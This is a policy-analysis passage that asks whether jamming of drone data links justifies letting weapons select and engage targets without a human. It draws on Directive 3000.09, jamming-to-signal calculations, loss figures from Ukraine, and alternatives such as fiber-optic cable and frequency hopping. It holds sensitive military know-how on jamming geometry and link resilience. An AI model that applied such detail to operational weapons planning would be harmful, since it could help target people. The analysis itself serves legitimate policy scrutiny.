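# Communications denial as a reason for giving weapons more autonomy

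## The argument that jamming requires autonomy

Most military drones are remotely piloted. A person on the ground, sometimes on another continent, steers the aircraft, watches its camera and decides whether to attack. The pilot relies on a data link, which is a radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the aircraft and returns video and status. An enemy can break a radio link by jamming it, which means transmitting noise or false signals so that the receiver cannot recover the real one. Terrain, distance and deliberate radio silence can also cut the link. Communications denial is the general term for all these conditions.

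Many officials, officers and manufacturers conclude from this weakness that weapons need more autonomy, meaning more ability to act without a person's instructions. The idea predates the war in Ukraine. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* already called for more autonomy, partly to reduce reliance on "full-time high-speed communications links". DARPA, the department's research agency, later based its CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) program on the same reasoning. The jamming of drones in Ukraine has since strengthened the argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports a belief that lethal autonomous weapons would allow operations where communications are degraded or denied.

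Jamming is a real problem that autonomy partly solves, but it does not settle which decisions a machine should take over. An argument for automating one kind of decision is easily applied to a very different kind.

### What the data link carries

According to the textbook chapter *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, the uplink lets the operator control a drone's navigation and the release of its payload (whatever the drone carries), while the downlink returns data from the sensors, the payload and the aircraft's own instruments. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a survey of drone security, also includes live video in the traffic between drone and operator. Drones that fly as a swarm also exchange data with each other, such as positions and sensor readings (*UAVs Meet LLMs*, 2025). Those messages may travel a much shorter distance than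 the ones to the ground station, so a swarm could lose its link to the ground station and still coordinate.

Nearly every human decision in a drone strike depends on this traffic. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2025, lists flight control, navigation, camera and payload operation, and terminal guidance (steering the drone onto its target at the end of the flight). Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, count three to six people for a single strike by a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft steered through its onboard camera. They include a pilot for each drone involved, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

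The engineer's work is finished before launch, but everyone else involved needs the communications link. The commander needs it in both directions, to receive images from the weapon and then send orders. Anyone who wants to call off an attack also needs both directions. If an ambulance pulls up beside the target and the uplink is down, the operator can see it but can't stop the attack.

A link can also be slow but still usable. Paul Scharre, author of a book on autonomous weapons, told Atherton (2018) that CODE's developers had to plan for no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, roughly the speed of a 1990s modem. In principle, he said, that could carry a snapshot of a military object about every other second. A person couldn't fly a drone using such pictures but might still be able to approve or reject an attack.

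### The argument in premises

Written out in steps, the case for autonomy goes like this:

1. In a serious war the data link will fail.
2. A weapon that needs the link is useless once it has failed.
3. No other remedy, such as a better link, is enough.
4. So the weapon must be able to carry on alone.
5. So commanders must allow it to use force alone.

The first premise is well supported as a general claim. Atherton points out that the American drone strikes of past decades depended on skies empty of hostile aircraft and a radio spectrum free of interference. Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told him to expect both congestion and "probably effective interference by the adversary". This forecast is about battlefields in general, and does not establish that a given drone will lose its link on a given mission, or for how long.

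On the second, Bondar and Mande write that most uncrewed systems become scrap once they lose the link, falling out of the sky or drifting off course. This is a little strong. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) says that small drones that lose their control link may hover, land or fly home, depending on how someone set the autopilot. A drone that flies home has failed in its mission, but it can fly again. So the claim that a drone without a link is "useless" is about the mission, and has to be checked for each one.

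Advocates pass over the third premise most quickly. In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, Goncharuk (2025), who heads a company that develops autonomous systems for drones, calls onboard intelligence "the only option" for a machine that cannot rely on its link or on satellite navigation. He does not discuss the fiber-optic cable that some drones in Ukraine trail behind them, which replaces the radio link with a physical one. Corbett does mention it, and notes that photographs show treetops there littered with cable. Cable has its own limits, but anyone who says that no other remedy exists should explain why cable is inadequate.

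Now suppose the first four steps all hold. The fifth still does not follow.

Corbett's own example shows this. A ground unit has to find certain enemy systems for the artillery, using small drones that carry cameras and possibly weapons. Jamming cuts the drones off soon after launch. Each drone then follows its preloaded tasks and flies to its assigned search areas, using inertial sensors and a map of its surroundings if GPS is also jammed. Software scans the video for objects on the target list. When it finds one, the drone estimates the coordinates, then flies back toward the place where it lost the link, and on toward its operator, until it can transmit what it found. The drone flies, searches and recognizes targets on its own, but it does not attack, and the people who receive the coordinates decide whether to fire.

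The example is fictional, and Corbett says that no single military drone yet combines all the abilities it requires. It also works only because artillery is within range and the target will still be there when the report arrives. But it does show that step 5 does not follow from step 4. To repair the argument, a proponent has to add that the mission fails unless the weapon attacks while the link is down. Even that would establish only a military need. Permitting the weapon to attack on its own also requires judging that the gain is worth the risk of hitting the wrong thing when nobody can intervene.

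Losing communications sometimes does mean that a weapon must select its own target. Nobody knows the position of a mobile air defense radar far behind enemy lines at launch, and if a drone had to fly home to report it, the radar might have moved long before the drone arrived. The attack can happen only if the weapon selects the radar itself. A bridge has a known position, so a person can select it before takeoff, and the drone only needs to navigate there without GPS. An intermediate case is a tank that an operator has already chosen on screen before losing the video link in the last kilometer. A drone that finishes that attack uses force without a link, but it carries out a person's choice of target. "Using force alone" covers both the radar and the tank, so anyone who asks for permission to do it should say which kind of case they mean.

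Goncharuk's evidence illustrates the gap. Some of his most persuasive material concerns ground robots that carry supplies and wounded soldiers, work that he says accounts for nearly 47 percent of Ukraine's ground-robot missions. A remotely operated robot that loses its link can leave a casualty in the line of fire. This risk strongly supports step 4 but does not support step 5.

### Four functions that need not go together

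A drone attack involves navigation, target recognition, target selection and engagement. Navigation is knowing where the drone is and getting it where it should go. Target recognition is labeling what the sensors pick up, for example as a tank or a truck. Target selection is identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, to engage. Engagement is using force against the target, whether the drone drops a bomb or dives into it. Engineers can automate any of these functions and leave the others to people.

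Some weapons already automate certain functions without being fully autonomous. Bondar and Mande describe navigation assistance and automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine, but say no one has yet fielded a weapon that is autonomous from end to end, though they think Russia's V2U drone comes closest. According to Yamada and Schaefer's *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (2025), operators tasked and launched the drones in Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack with over a hundred drones, while autonomy handled distributed navigation, timing and keeping the aircraft out of each other's way.

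The distinction between recognition and selection is the hardest to see and probably the most important. Software that labels an object "tank" has recognized it, but somebody still has to decide whether to attack that particular tank at that moment. While the link works, a person can make that decision. If the designers have set the drone to attack anything with the right label once the link drops, the same camera and software, with the same error rate, now select targets without a person involved.

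### Three classes of weapon

American policy draws its lines in the same place. The governing directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by the operator's role in targeting, with little regard to how sophisticated the machine is. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022), Gregory Allen stresses that the threshold is the ability to "select and engage targets", so a missile that optimizes its own flight path does not cross it.

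Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile is a familiar example. A pilot selects an enemy aircraft and launches the missile, which may then track the target, time its attack and home in without help. It is still semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Allen's example is the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that does not need machine learning to do this. In autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, and flies into the source.

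An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets an operator step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. An example is a ship's defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. This class is a subset of autonomous weapons, and communications denial affects it more directly than any other class. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link or physical controls. The sailor has physical controls, but the supervisor of a distant drone has only the link. Once the link fails, the drone is an autonomous weapon without supervision, even if it is officially classed as supervised.

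Under the directive's glossary, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if it attacks a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as such a group. A drone with orders to attack any tank of a certain model in a certain valley is therefore selecting its own targets, even if the orders define the valley's boundaries precisely.

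The Congressional Research Service matches the three classes to the popular phrases "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (operator-supervised) and "out of the loop" (autonomous without supervision). It quotes the phrase "human operator" from the 2012 definitions. The 2023 text has only "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the 2023 text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. Bondar and Mande report that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the directive may change again or may already have changed.

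### Arguments from speed and from manpower

People who argue that jamming requires autonomy often also give two other reasons for it, that machines decide faster than people and that one person cannot fly many drones. The Defense Science Board (2016), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, lists rapid decision-making, intermittent communications and the complexity of coordinated action as separate problems that autonomy can ease. One can distinguish these reasons by asking whether each would still hold if the data link never failed.

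The argument from speed applies even when communications work perfectly. Bob Work, a former senior Pentagon official, told Atherton that humans will not keep up with electronic warfare systems that scan the spectrum and jam on their own, so machines will have to fight machines. Humans may also be too slow to defend a ship against a salvo of missiles, even if the operator is sitting next to the gun. This is a strong argument for letting machines act in contests that last seconds, but it doesn't support giving autonomy to a drone that hunts vehicles for an hour where communications are jammed.

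Manpower is another reason to give weapons more autonomy, whether or not communications are jammed. Goncharuk cites a member of a Ukrainian drone unit who reports a serious shortage of pilots and says they need at least three months of training to reach a basic level. DARPA used both the manpower and jamming arguments for its CODE program. The program manager, Jean-Charles Ledé, said in a DARPA release that CODE would reduce reliance on both "high-bandwidth communication and deep crew bench". These two aims partly conflict, because one person who supervises many drones still has to receive information from them. DARPA's *CODE* page describes a mission supervisor who would approve or disapprove the actions that the team of aircraft recommends, which requires at least a low-bandwidth link.

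The evidence therefore has to support the specific kind of autonomy being requested. Figures on pilot shortages do not show that a weapon should attack when nobody can communicate with it. Bondar and Mande expect software at a headquarters to assign targets to hundreds of drones. The reason for automating those decisions is the volume of data and the pace at which they must be made. Jamming does not justify it, because the software itself needs working links to the drones.

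### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

DARPA and the department's planners have argued for autonomy in flight, coordination and data handling. Goncharuk goes furthest, calling for machines that carry out entire missions without human instructions and, within five years, machines that can determine their own missions. He quotes Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's revision as a Pentagon official, as saying that Ukraine has shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary where jamming disrupts remote piloting. But "AI-enabled" is a broad term that would cover a drone that only follows a target its pilot has chosen. In *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, published in War on the Rocks, Scharre supports uncrewed aircraft but calls the expectation of "fully autonomous" systems a common pitfall.

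The critics mostly accept that links fail but dispute step 5. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomy is valuable when communications are denied, but still asks Congress for a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2013), called for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting by free-ranging robots, which would still allow autonomous movement. The ICRC (2022) would limit the types of target and the situations, duration, area and scale of use, and would also require effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. Jamming can make that supervision impossible, because a remote supervisor cannot deactivate a weapon that no signal reaches. The ICRC (2026) has since warned that states are loosening the limits on where,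 and against what, such weapons may operate, and has called for binding rules. There is a separate dispute about what human control should mean when links fail.

### The order of questions

Anyone judging a claim that jamming makes autonomy necessary should assess the communications link before the ethics of force. If the link will probably hold, or a cable or relay would keep a person connected, communications denial doesn't justify the autonomy, and the proposal must be justified by speed or manpower instead. The questions below should be asked about a specific weapon on a specific mission, because the answers for a radar-hunting weapon and a supply robot have little in common.

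1. Will the link fail, where, and for how long?
2. Could the force keep a person connected some other way, even over a thin link?
3. If not, which functions would autonomy take over, and has anyone demonstrated that it can perform them?
4. What may the weapon do once the link has dropped, and in particular, may it attack a target that no person has selected?
5. Which class does that put it in under Directive 3000.09, and what approval does it need?
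6. Have testers tried it with the link cut and an enemy working against it, and how would anyone know that it was failing?
7. What human judgment remains, and did the person who exercised it before launch know enough?

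## Establishing whether and when the link will fail

Whether jamming breaks a link depends on how strong the jammer's noise is relative to the operator's signal at the receiver, so a drone can have a good link at one end of its flight and none at the other. Anyone who claims that the link "will fail" therefore has to specify where along the flight.

### How jamming breaks a link

Radio waves spread out as they travel. A receiver that moves twice as far from a transmitter gets a quarter of the power. In open space, this gives a simple formula for the strength of the jamming relative to the wanted signal, known as the jamming-to-signal ratio:

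J/S = (jammer radiated power / operator radiated power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

The relevant distances are from the jammer to the receiver and from the transmitter to the receiver. For commands, the receiver is the one on the drone. Every radio tolerates some ratio of jamming power to signal power, and the link fails above that ratio.

Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack a target 10 km away, and a jammer at the target radiates ten times the operator's power. The link works until the jamming that reaches the drone is 100 times as strong as the operator's signal. Halfway there, the drone is 5 km from both transmitters, so the jamming is only 10 times as strong and the link holds easily. With 2.4 km to go, the drone is 7.6 km from the operator. Squaring 7.6/2.4 gives about 10, and multiplying by the jammer's tenfold power advantage gives about 100, so the link fails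 there and stays down until impact. At 100 km/h, the drone covers those last 2.4 km in about 86 seconds.

So even against a much stronger jammer, the operator keeps control for three-quarters of the flight. More jamming power helps less than one might expect, because the formula squares the distances but not the power. Here is the same example with only the jammer's power changed:

| Jammer power relative to operator | Link fails in the last | Time at 100 km/h |
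|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3 km | 11 seconds |
| Equal | 0.9 km | 33 seconds |
| Ten times | 2.4 km | 86 seconds |
| A hundred times | 5 km | 3 minutes |

The top row matters because small jammers are now common. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that jammers shrank during 2023 from multi-ton truck systems to devices of 1 to 30 kg. A soldier or vehicle under attack can carry one, which puts the jammer at the target, where it works best. The study also says that jamming or terrain often cuts the link in the last few hundred meters, which is about the distance the formula gives for a weak jammer at the target.

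### The video link can fail first

The video travels the other way, so an enemy who wants to jam the picture has to overpower it at the pilot's end.

In Ukraine, the video link seems to be weaker than the control link. Schwennesen, who visited a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, reports in *Eyewitness to war* that the control links his team saw there resist Russian jamming well, while video remains an acute vulnerability for both sides. An engineer told him that the Russians are trying to blind the pilot and have no interest in taking over the drone. Analog video, which most frontline drones still use, occupies a wide band and is easy to detect and overpower.

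The formula produces a different pattern for video. The jammer's distance from the pilot is now fixed at 10 km, and the ratio worsens as the drone flies away because the drone's video signal fades. Suppose, for illustration, that the jammer radiates ten times as much power as the drone's small video transmitter and that the picture breaks up at a ratio of 1. The pilot then loses the picture when the drone is 3.2 km out, with 6.8 km still to fly. For most of that remaining distance, the drone would still obey commands, but the pilot couldn't see where it was going.

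Real jammers on the ground would often have no clear path to a pilot 10 km away. This is presumably why the Russian jammers Schwennesen describes work from elevated positions. But the example still shows that "the link fails" is incomplete unless it specifies the direction.

### What the formula leaves out

Terrain is the biggest omission. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) attack drones. His drones began to lose contact near the ground because obstacles came between them and an operator up to 10 km away. A hill or tall building could put a target out of reach even without jamming. Pilots sometimes worked around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that inertia would take it there, which made them much less precise against anything as small as a doorway.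 A hill can also help the operator if it stands between the drone and a jammer, because it blocks the jammer's noise.

The operator and the jammer crew can also each deliver more power to the drone by aiming a directional antenna at it. The jamming-to-signal ratio falls if the drone's own antenna is less sensitive in the jammer's direction.

The formula also assumes that all of the jammer's power lands in the receiver's channel. A jammer whose operator doesn't know the channel has to spread its power over many. If it covers a band a hundred times as wide as the link's channel, only a hundredth of its power lands in that channel, and the 2.4 km in the example shrinks to about 300 meters.

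The formula also assumes that the jammer is on. Jajcay points out that Russian jammers stopped Russian drones from flying too, so jamming also hampers the side that uses it. A jammer that runs for twenty minutes around an assault poses a very different problem from one that runs all day.

Despite these limits, the formula gives a first estimate that a claimant can correct with real measurements. It also exposes claims that make no sense, such as one that treats a portable jammer at the target as a reason for a drone to have autonomy from takeoff.

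### Kinds of communications denial

People use "denied communications" for situations that have little in common except that an operator can't rely on the link.

**Loss near the target** is the case in the worked example. It lasts for seconds or a minute or two, and the operator has usually seen the target before losing the picture. It is the main argument for terminal guidance but a poor argument for letting a drone search for targets by itself.

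**Loss over a long mission.** A drone that flies far beyond its operator's horizon needs relays, satellites or a phone network, and may lose them long before it reaches the target. Axe (2026), in *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves*, reports that Ukrainian special operations forces plan for their medium-range strike drones to lose contact occasionally because of weather, terrain or jamming.

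A link may also fail because its provider cuts off service. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, this degraded Russia's ability to target Ukrainian logistics at longer ranges. No formula could have predicted the cutoff. A military that depends on a private company for its link should include the company's decisions when it assesses how the link could fail.

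Distance alone doesn't prove that the link will fail. Schwennesen describes Ukrainian drones that carry control signals and video over commercial cellular networks, and cites Operation Spiderweb, which struck deep inside Russia, as an example of the reach this allows.

**Intermittent or narrow links** are connections that exist but are slow, delayed or unreliable. Jajcay says that on busy parts of the front, as many as a dozen drone teams competed for a handful of frequencies, and a team could wait half an hour for a free one. Kostiuk and colleagues call communication the central constraint on ground robots, and mention that the robots' Starlink connections drop out under foliage.

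How much a delay matters depends on the operator's task. Schwennesen writes that the difference between a delay of 20 milliseconds and one of 100 can decide whether an FPV attack succeeds. A person who only looks at still images and approves or rejects attacks, as CODE's developers had in mind, would hardly notice such a delay.

Transmitting gives away a position. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper for the London think tank RUSI, notes that reconnaissance drone teams expose themselves this way and cannot move quickly once the enemy has found them, because their equipment can weigh up to 1.5 tonnes. A commander might well order radio silence to protect them.

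A force can also jam its own links. Watling describes aggressive jamming before and during Ukrainian assaults, which protects the troops from Russian drones but also interferes with the control of Ukrainian ones. Jajcay's team sometimes couldn't fly for hours because its own side was jamming. In all these cases the force loses the link through its own decision, which it could change. A claimant who relies on radio silence should explain why the operator can't break it for the second or two it would take to send an order to attack or abort.

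### Satellite navigation is a separate problem

Losing the data link is different from losing satellite navigation, although jamming often causes both and people who argue for autonomy tend to present them as one loss. The data link connects the drone to a person, while satellite navigation, such as GPS, is used to determine the drone's position. Either can fail without the other, so a pilot may still receive clear video from a drone that has lost its position.

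Schwennesen says that frontline pilots in Ukraine assume satellite navigation will be jammed, so many short-range FPV drones carry no receiver for it, and their pilots steer by landmarks. Larger drones need other methods. Some have antennas that filter out jamming and hold on to the weak satellite signal. Others take bearings from fixed transmitters on the ground, but beyond 10 km these are typically accurate only to tens of meters. The drones in Axe's article point a camera downward and match the landscape to a stored database. None of these methods selects a target. If the problem is that drones get lost, the remedy is better navigation, which raises few of the questions that come with letting a weapon choose whom to attack.

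The confusion also affects the statistics, because some of the most dramatic figures about jamming in Ukraine concern munitions that no one pilots. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, fell from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites figures that the Ukrainian armed forces gave to RUSI, according to which nearly 70 percent of GMLRS guided rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 percent in 2025.

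These numbers don't measure failures of data links, because nobody steers an Excalibur shell or a GMLRS rocket after launch. The rocket figures also don't isolate the effect of navigation jamming. The same article reports that Russian air defenses learned to shoot down more of the rockets, and that finding a target's exact coordinates remains difficult. The fall to 8 percent therefore doesn't prove that weapons need to select their own targets.

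### What the counts from Ukraine show

The most useful public count of link failures covers a single drone team, whose statistics Jajcay kept during his six months with it in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. Of the team's sorties, 43 percent hit the intended target and detonated. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. About 3 percent failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least another 3 percent because of interference from other drones. If these categories don't overlap, radio problems caused about 37 percent of all sorties to fail, or roughly two-thirds of the failures.

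The 31 percent could overstate or understate how often jamming denies the link. Jajcay says that commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the losses. But his figures exclude missions that the team declined because it knew they would fail, and jamming was one of the reasons. Counting those missions lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent. He does not give the total number of sorties. The cause of each failure is also hard to determine, since a hill, a faulty transmitter and a jammer can all leave a pilot looking at static.

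His drones were also about as easy to jam as drones can be, because they used cheap, unencrypted analog radios. Links that hop between frequencies were still rare, and his unit had no drones controlled by fiber-optic cable. His percentages are good evidence about that kind of drone in that sector but weak evidence about an expensive American one.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Schwennesen's finding that control links now hold up well is based on what technical experts on his team noted during the workshop visit, not on a count of flights. Kostiuk and colleagues, who interviewed soldiers and developers, report that links often fail in the last few hundred meters but give no percentage.

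The units that do the jamming report much higher numbers. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) claims that the corps suppresses "up to 95%" of enemy drones with electronic warfare. The corps published this on a day that honors its jamming specialists, and "up to" means the figure is a maximum. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days* repeats another unit's own count, in which 646 of the 696 drones were FPVs. The total works out to about 37 drones a day, but calculating a loss rate would also require knowing how many Russian drones flew.

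The 31 percent and 95 percent figures can both be right. Jajcay's 31 percent is an average over all sorties, including many that met no jammer, while the corps is describing what happens to drones that fly into its defenses. Jajcay also writes that FPV operations became "effectively impossible" when jammers were available and switched on. Jamming is close to total in some places at some times and absent in others, and an average does not show this variation. Watling similarly says that electronic warfare can deny radio-controlled FPVs a *part* of the battlefield.

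Watling reviewed Ukrainian military statistics for 2025 and found that most FPV kills happen within 3 km of the forward Ukrainian positions, on either side. Watling attributes this mainly to Russian attacks on drone pilots, which have pushed the pilots back from the front and so shortened their reach. The 3 km figure is therefore not a measure of the distance at which links fail.

### Old figures go out of date quickly

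Much of what people still quote about jamming in Ukraine is out of date. The best-known figure, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, comes from a May 2023 RUSI report (reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2023) and covers losses from every cause. Russia had at least one major jamming system for roughly every 10 km of front, according to the report, but it gives no figure for how many of the losses those systems caused.

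EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* quotes a Russian anti-drone commander who said that only 10 of every 100 Ukrainian drones got through. He credited both jamming and high ground that blocked the operators' signals, so even by his account jamming did not stop all of the other 90. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, apparently from late 2024, is about Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones. Those mostly flew to preset coordinates at the time, so the 45 percent probably reflects lost navigation far more than lost contact with operators.

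Loss rates from jamming also change within months. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New Frontiers and Innovations in the FPV Drone Wars* reports that Ukrainian operators drastically reduced their losses to jamming in the winter of 2023–24, according to accounts from both sides. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes Ukrainian strikes on Russian electronic warfare sites in 2026, which opened gaps in the jamming until Russia filled them. Last year's loss rate is therefore a poor guide to next year's, and an even poorer one to losses in a war between other countries with other radios. It is just as rash to assume that a link that works today will keep working.

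### What a claimant should show

Anyone who cites communications denial to justify a particular kind of autonomy should be able to say where the link fails, how long it stays down and how much of it is lost. The percentage of drones lost is not enough to justify that autonomy, even if the figure is accurate.

A claim about where the link will fail should specify the drone's distance from the target and the operator, its altitude, and which jammers are assumed to be present and switched on. Whoever makes the claim can start from the formula, but should then test the actual radio in many flights over similar terrain against a realistic jammer, and publish the flights in which the link held as well as those in which it failed. If a drone crashes, its onboard records may be lost, but the ground station still has a record of when the video broke up and the last position the drone reported.

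The length of the outage matters, because a drone that loses contact for the last eleven seconds of its flight is in a different position from one that loses it for an hour. It also matters whether the link comes back. If a drone regains contact whenever it climbs or clears a ridge, an operator may be able to approve an attack at one of those moments.

An estimate of how completely the link will fail needs to cover commands and video separately, and give the data rate and delay that remain for each. If a drone loses its video but still receives commands, it can obey an order to abort, provided that someone can see the target by other means, perhaps from a second drone. If it can send only an occasional still image and receive a short reply, a person can no longer fly it remotely but may still be able to decide whether it attacks.

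Jajcay's count, the best available, shows that jamming brought down nearly a third of one team's sorties, but not whether the typical drone lost its link 200 meters from the target or 5 km away. A developer could reasonably cite it to sell a drone that steers itself through the last few hundred meters, but would need evidence of a much longer and more complete loss to get permission for a drone to roam for an hour and pick its own targets.

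## Checking whether a human can be kept on the link

A force that expects jamming has several options besides making the weapon autonomous. It can replace the radio with a cable, use a radio that resists jamming, relay the signal through another aircraft or send it by satellite. It can also destroy the jammer, or have a person choose the target before the drone flies into the jamming. Each of these fails in some conditions, so the premise that only autonomy will work has to be tested against a particular mission. An alternative doesn't have to restore the full link, because a person can choose targets over a link that is too slow for flying the drone.

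### Fiber-optic cable

A fiber-optic drone carries a spool of glass fiber that unwinds behind it in flight. The other end of the fiber plugs into the operator's control unit. Commands and video travel through the fiber as light, so there is no radio link to jam. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, the enemy also has no radio signal to detect, and the drone can fly just above the ground, along trenches and inside buildings without losing its connection.

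This is the clearest example of countering jamming without giving the machine any decisions. The pilot has live video and full control until impact, including the last few hundred meters, where radio drones often lose their link. A pilot who notices at the last moment that the truck ahead is an ambulance can still turn the drone away.

Russia first used these drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region and depended on a single supply road. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in the seven months of fighting there, and attributes part of that result to the drones. Troops who depended on one road would have been vulnerable to many weapons, so the ratio doesn't measure what the cable contributed. But the drones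 clearly worked, and both armies soon flew them along the whole front.

Human-controlled drones can also wait for a target. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) describes a Russian model, the Knyaz Vandal, that crews often use as a "sitter" for ambushes. People often propose using autonomous weapons to wait for a vehicle whose position nobody knew at launch, but here a person watches and picks the vehicle.

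The main limits are range and weight. Ukrainska Pravda reports that in January 2026 most Ukrainian units flew fiber drones 15 to 25 km, though some teams went much further. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable* reports that the manufacturer Ptashka Drones released footage of a strike on a tank that it said was 50 km away, and Kostiuk and colleagues mention reports of 65 km for Russian drones. Such records are a poor guide to ordinary use. A spool can weigh more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that Russia's 50 km drones were rarely used because they were heavy, slow, sensitive to wind and limited in maneuverability (Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov* (2025)).

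The fiber is also fragile. A manufacturer told Ukrainska Pravda that one kink or an uneven winding ruins the spool. A drone crew commander said a vehicle had made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Soldiers on the ground can cut the fiber too. The article gives no failure rate to compare with Jajcay's radio drones, 43 percent of which hit their targets.

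Fiber has also become more expensive. The drone maker VYRIY says the price of suitable fiber rose from about $4 to $29 per kilometer in less than three months in early 2026, according to EMPR.media's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage*. Both armies were buying more, as were companies building data centers. By November, the cable for a 30 km drone could cost nearly $1,000, according to a Financial Times report summarized in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in 404 Media's *war and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber* said in May that the price of a 50 km spool had risen from $300 to $2,500 and that troops were using fiber less than before.

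Estimates of how many drones use cable vary widely. In mid-2025, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces estimated that 15 to 20 percent of Russian FPV drones used it (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*). In January 2026, a Ukrainian officer told Ukrainska Pravda that no more than 15 percent of all drones on the front did, a broader category that presumably includes reconnaissance drones. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gives 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia in April 2026, without naming a source.

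Delivery figures make the 32 percent more believable. The Ukrainian military received 374,000 fiber drones through central contracts in 2025, and more than 92 percent as many in under four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. At that pace, Ukraine would receive about a million in a year, a third of the three million FPV drones that UA.News says it planned to build. But the soldier's remark suggests that the pace may not have lasted. Most small attack drones probably still fly by radio, but fiber drones have been delivered in large enough numbers to show that they are a practical alternative.

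### Radios that are harder to jam

In frequency hopping, one form of spread spectrum, the transmitter and receiver jump between channels in a shared order. A jammer that cannot follow them has to spread its power thinly across the channels. In another form of spread spectrum, the transmitter uses a code to spread each message across a wide band. A receiver with the same code can reassemble the message, while the jamming stays spread out.

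The protection gained by spreading a signal is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate. A link that sends 50 kilobits per second across a band 5 MHz wide can tolerate about 100 times more jamming than one without spreading. Live video at 5 megabits per second would fill the same band and gain almost nothing. A link that carries only still images and an operator's yes or no is therefore much easier to protect than one used to fly a drone by video.

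Ukrainian control links already use frequency hopping. Schwennesen describes MILELRS, a system built from cheap commercial parts that warns the pilot of jamming, switches channels automatically and can use several receivers. An enemy could in theory predict its hopping pattern and imitate the signal, but Russian units have had more success with plain noise jamming. For video, Ukrainian engineers use frequencies above 7 GHz, outside the usual commercial bands, or hide the signal among satellite traffic. Digital video holds up better than analog, but it costs more and adds delay.

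Directional antennas can also help. An operator's antenna that concentrates the signal tenfold toward the drone has the same effect as a transmitter ten times as powerful. In the earlier example, where a jammer at the target has ten times the operator's power, this would shorten the stretch without commands from 2.4 km to 0.9 km. An antenna on the drone that receives mainly from behind, where the operator is, helps too, but much less if a second jammer is also behind the drone. According to Schwennesen, the filtering antennas that protect satellite navigation on some larger drones are expensive and need a lot of processing power.

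A strong enough jammer close to the receiver can still defeat all these radios, and so can a hill.

### Relays, mesh networks and mobile phone networks

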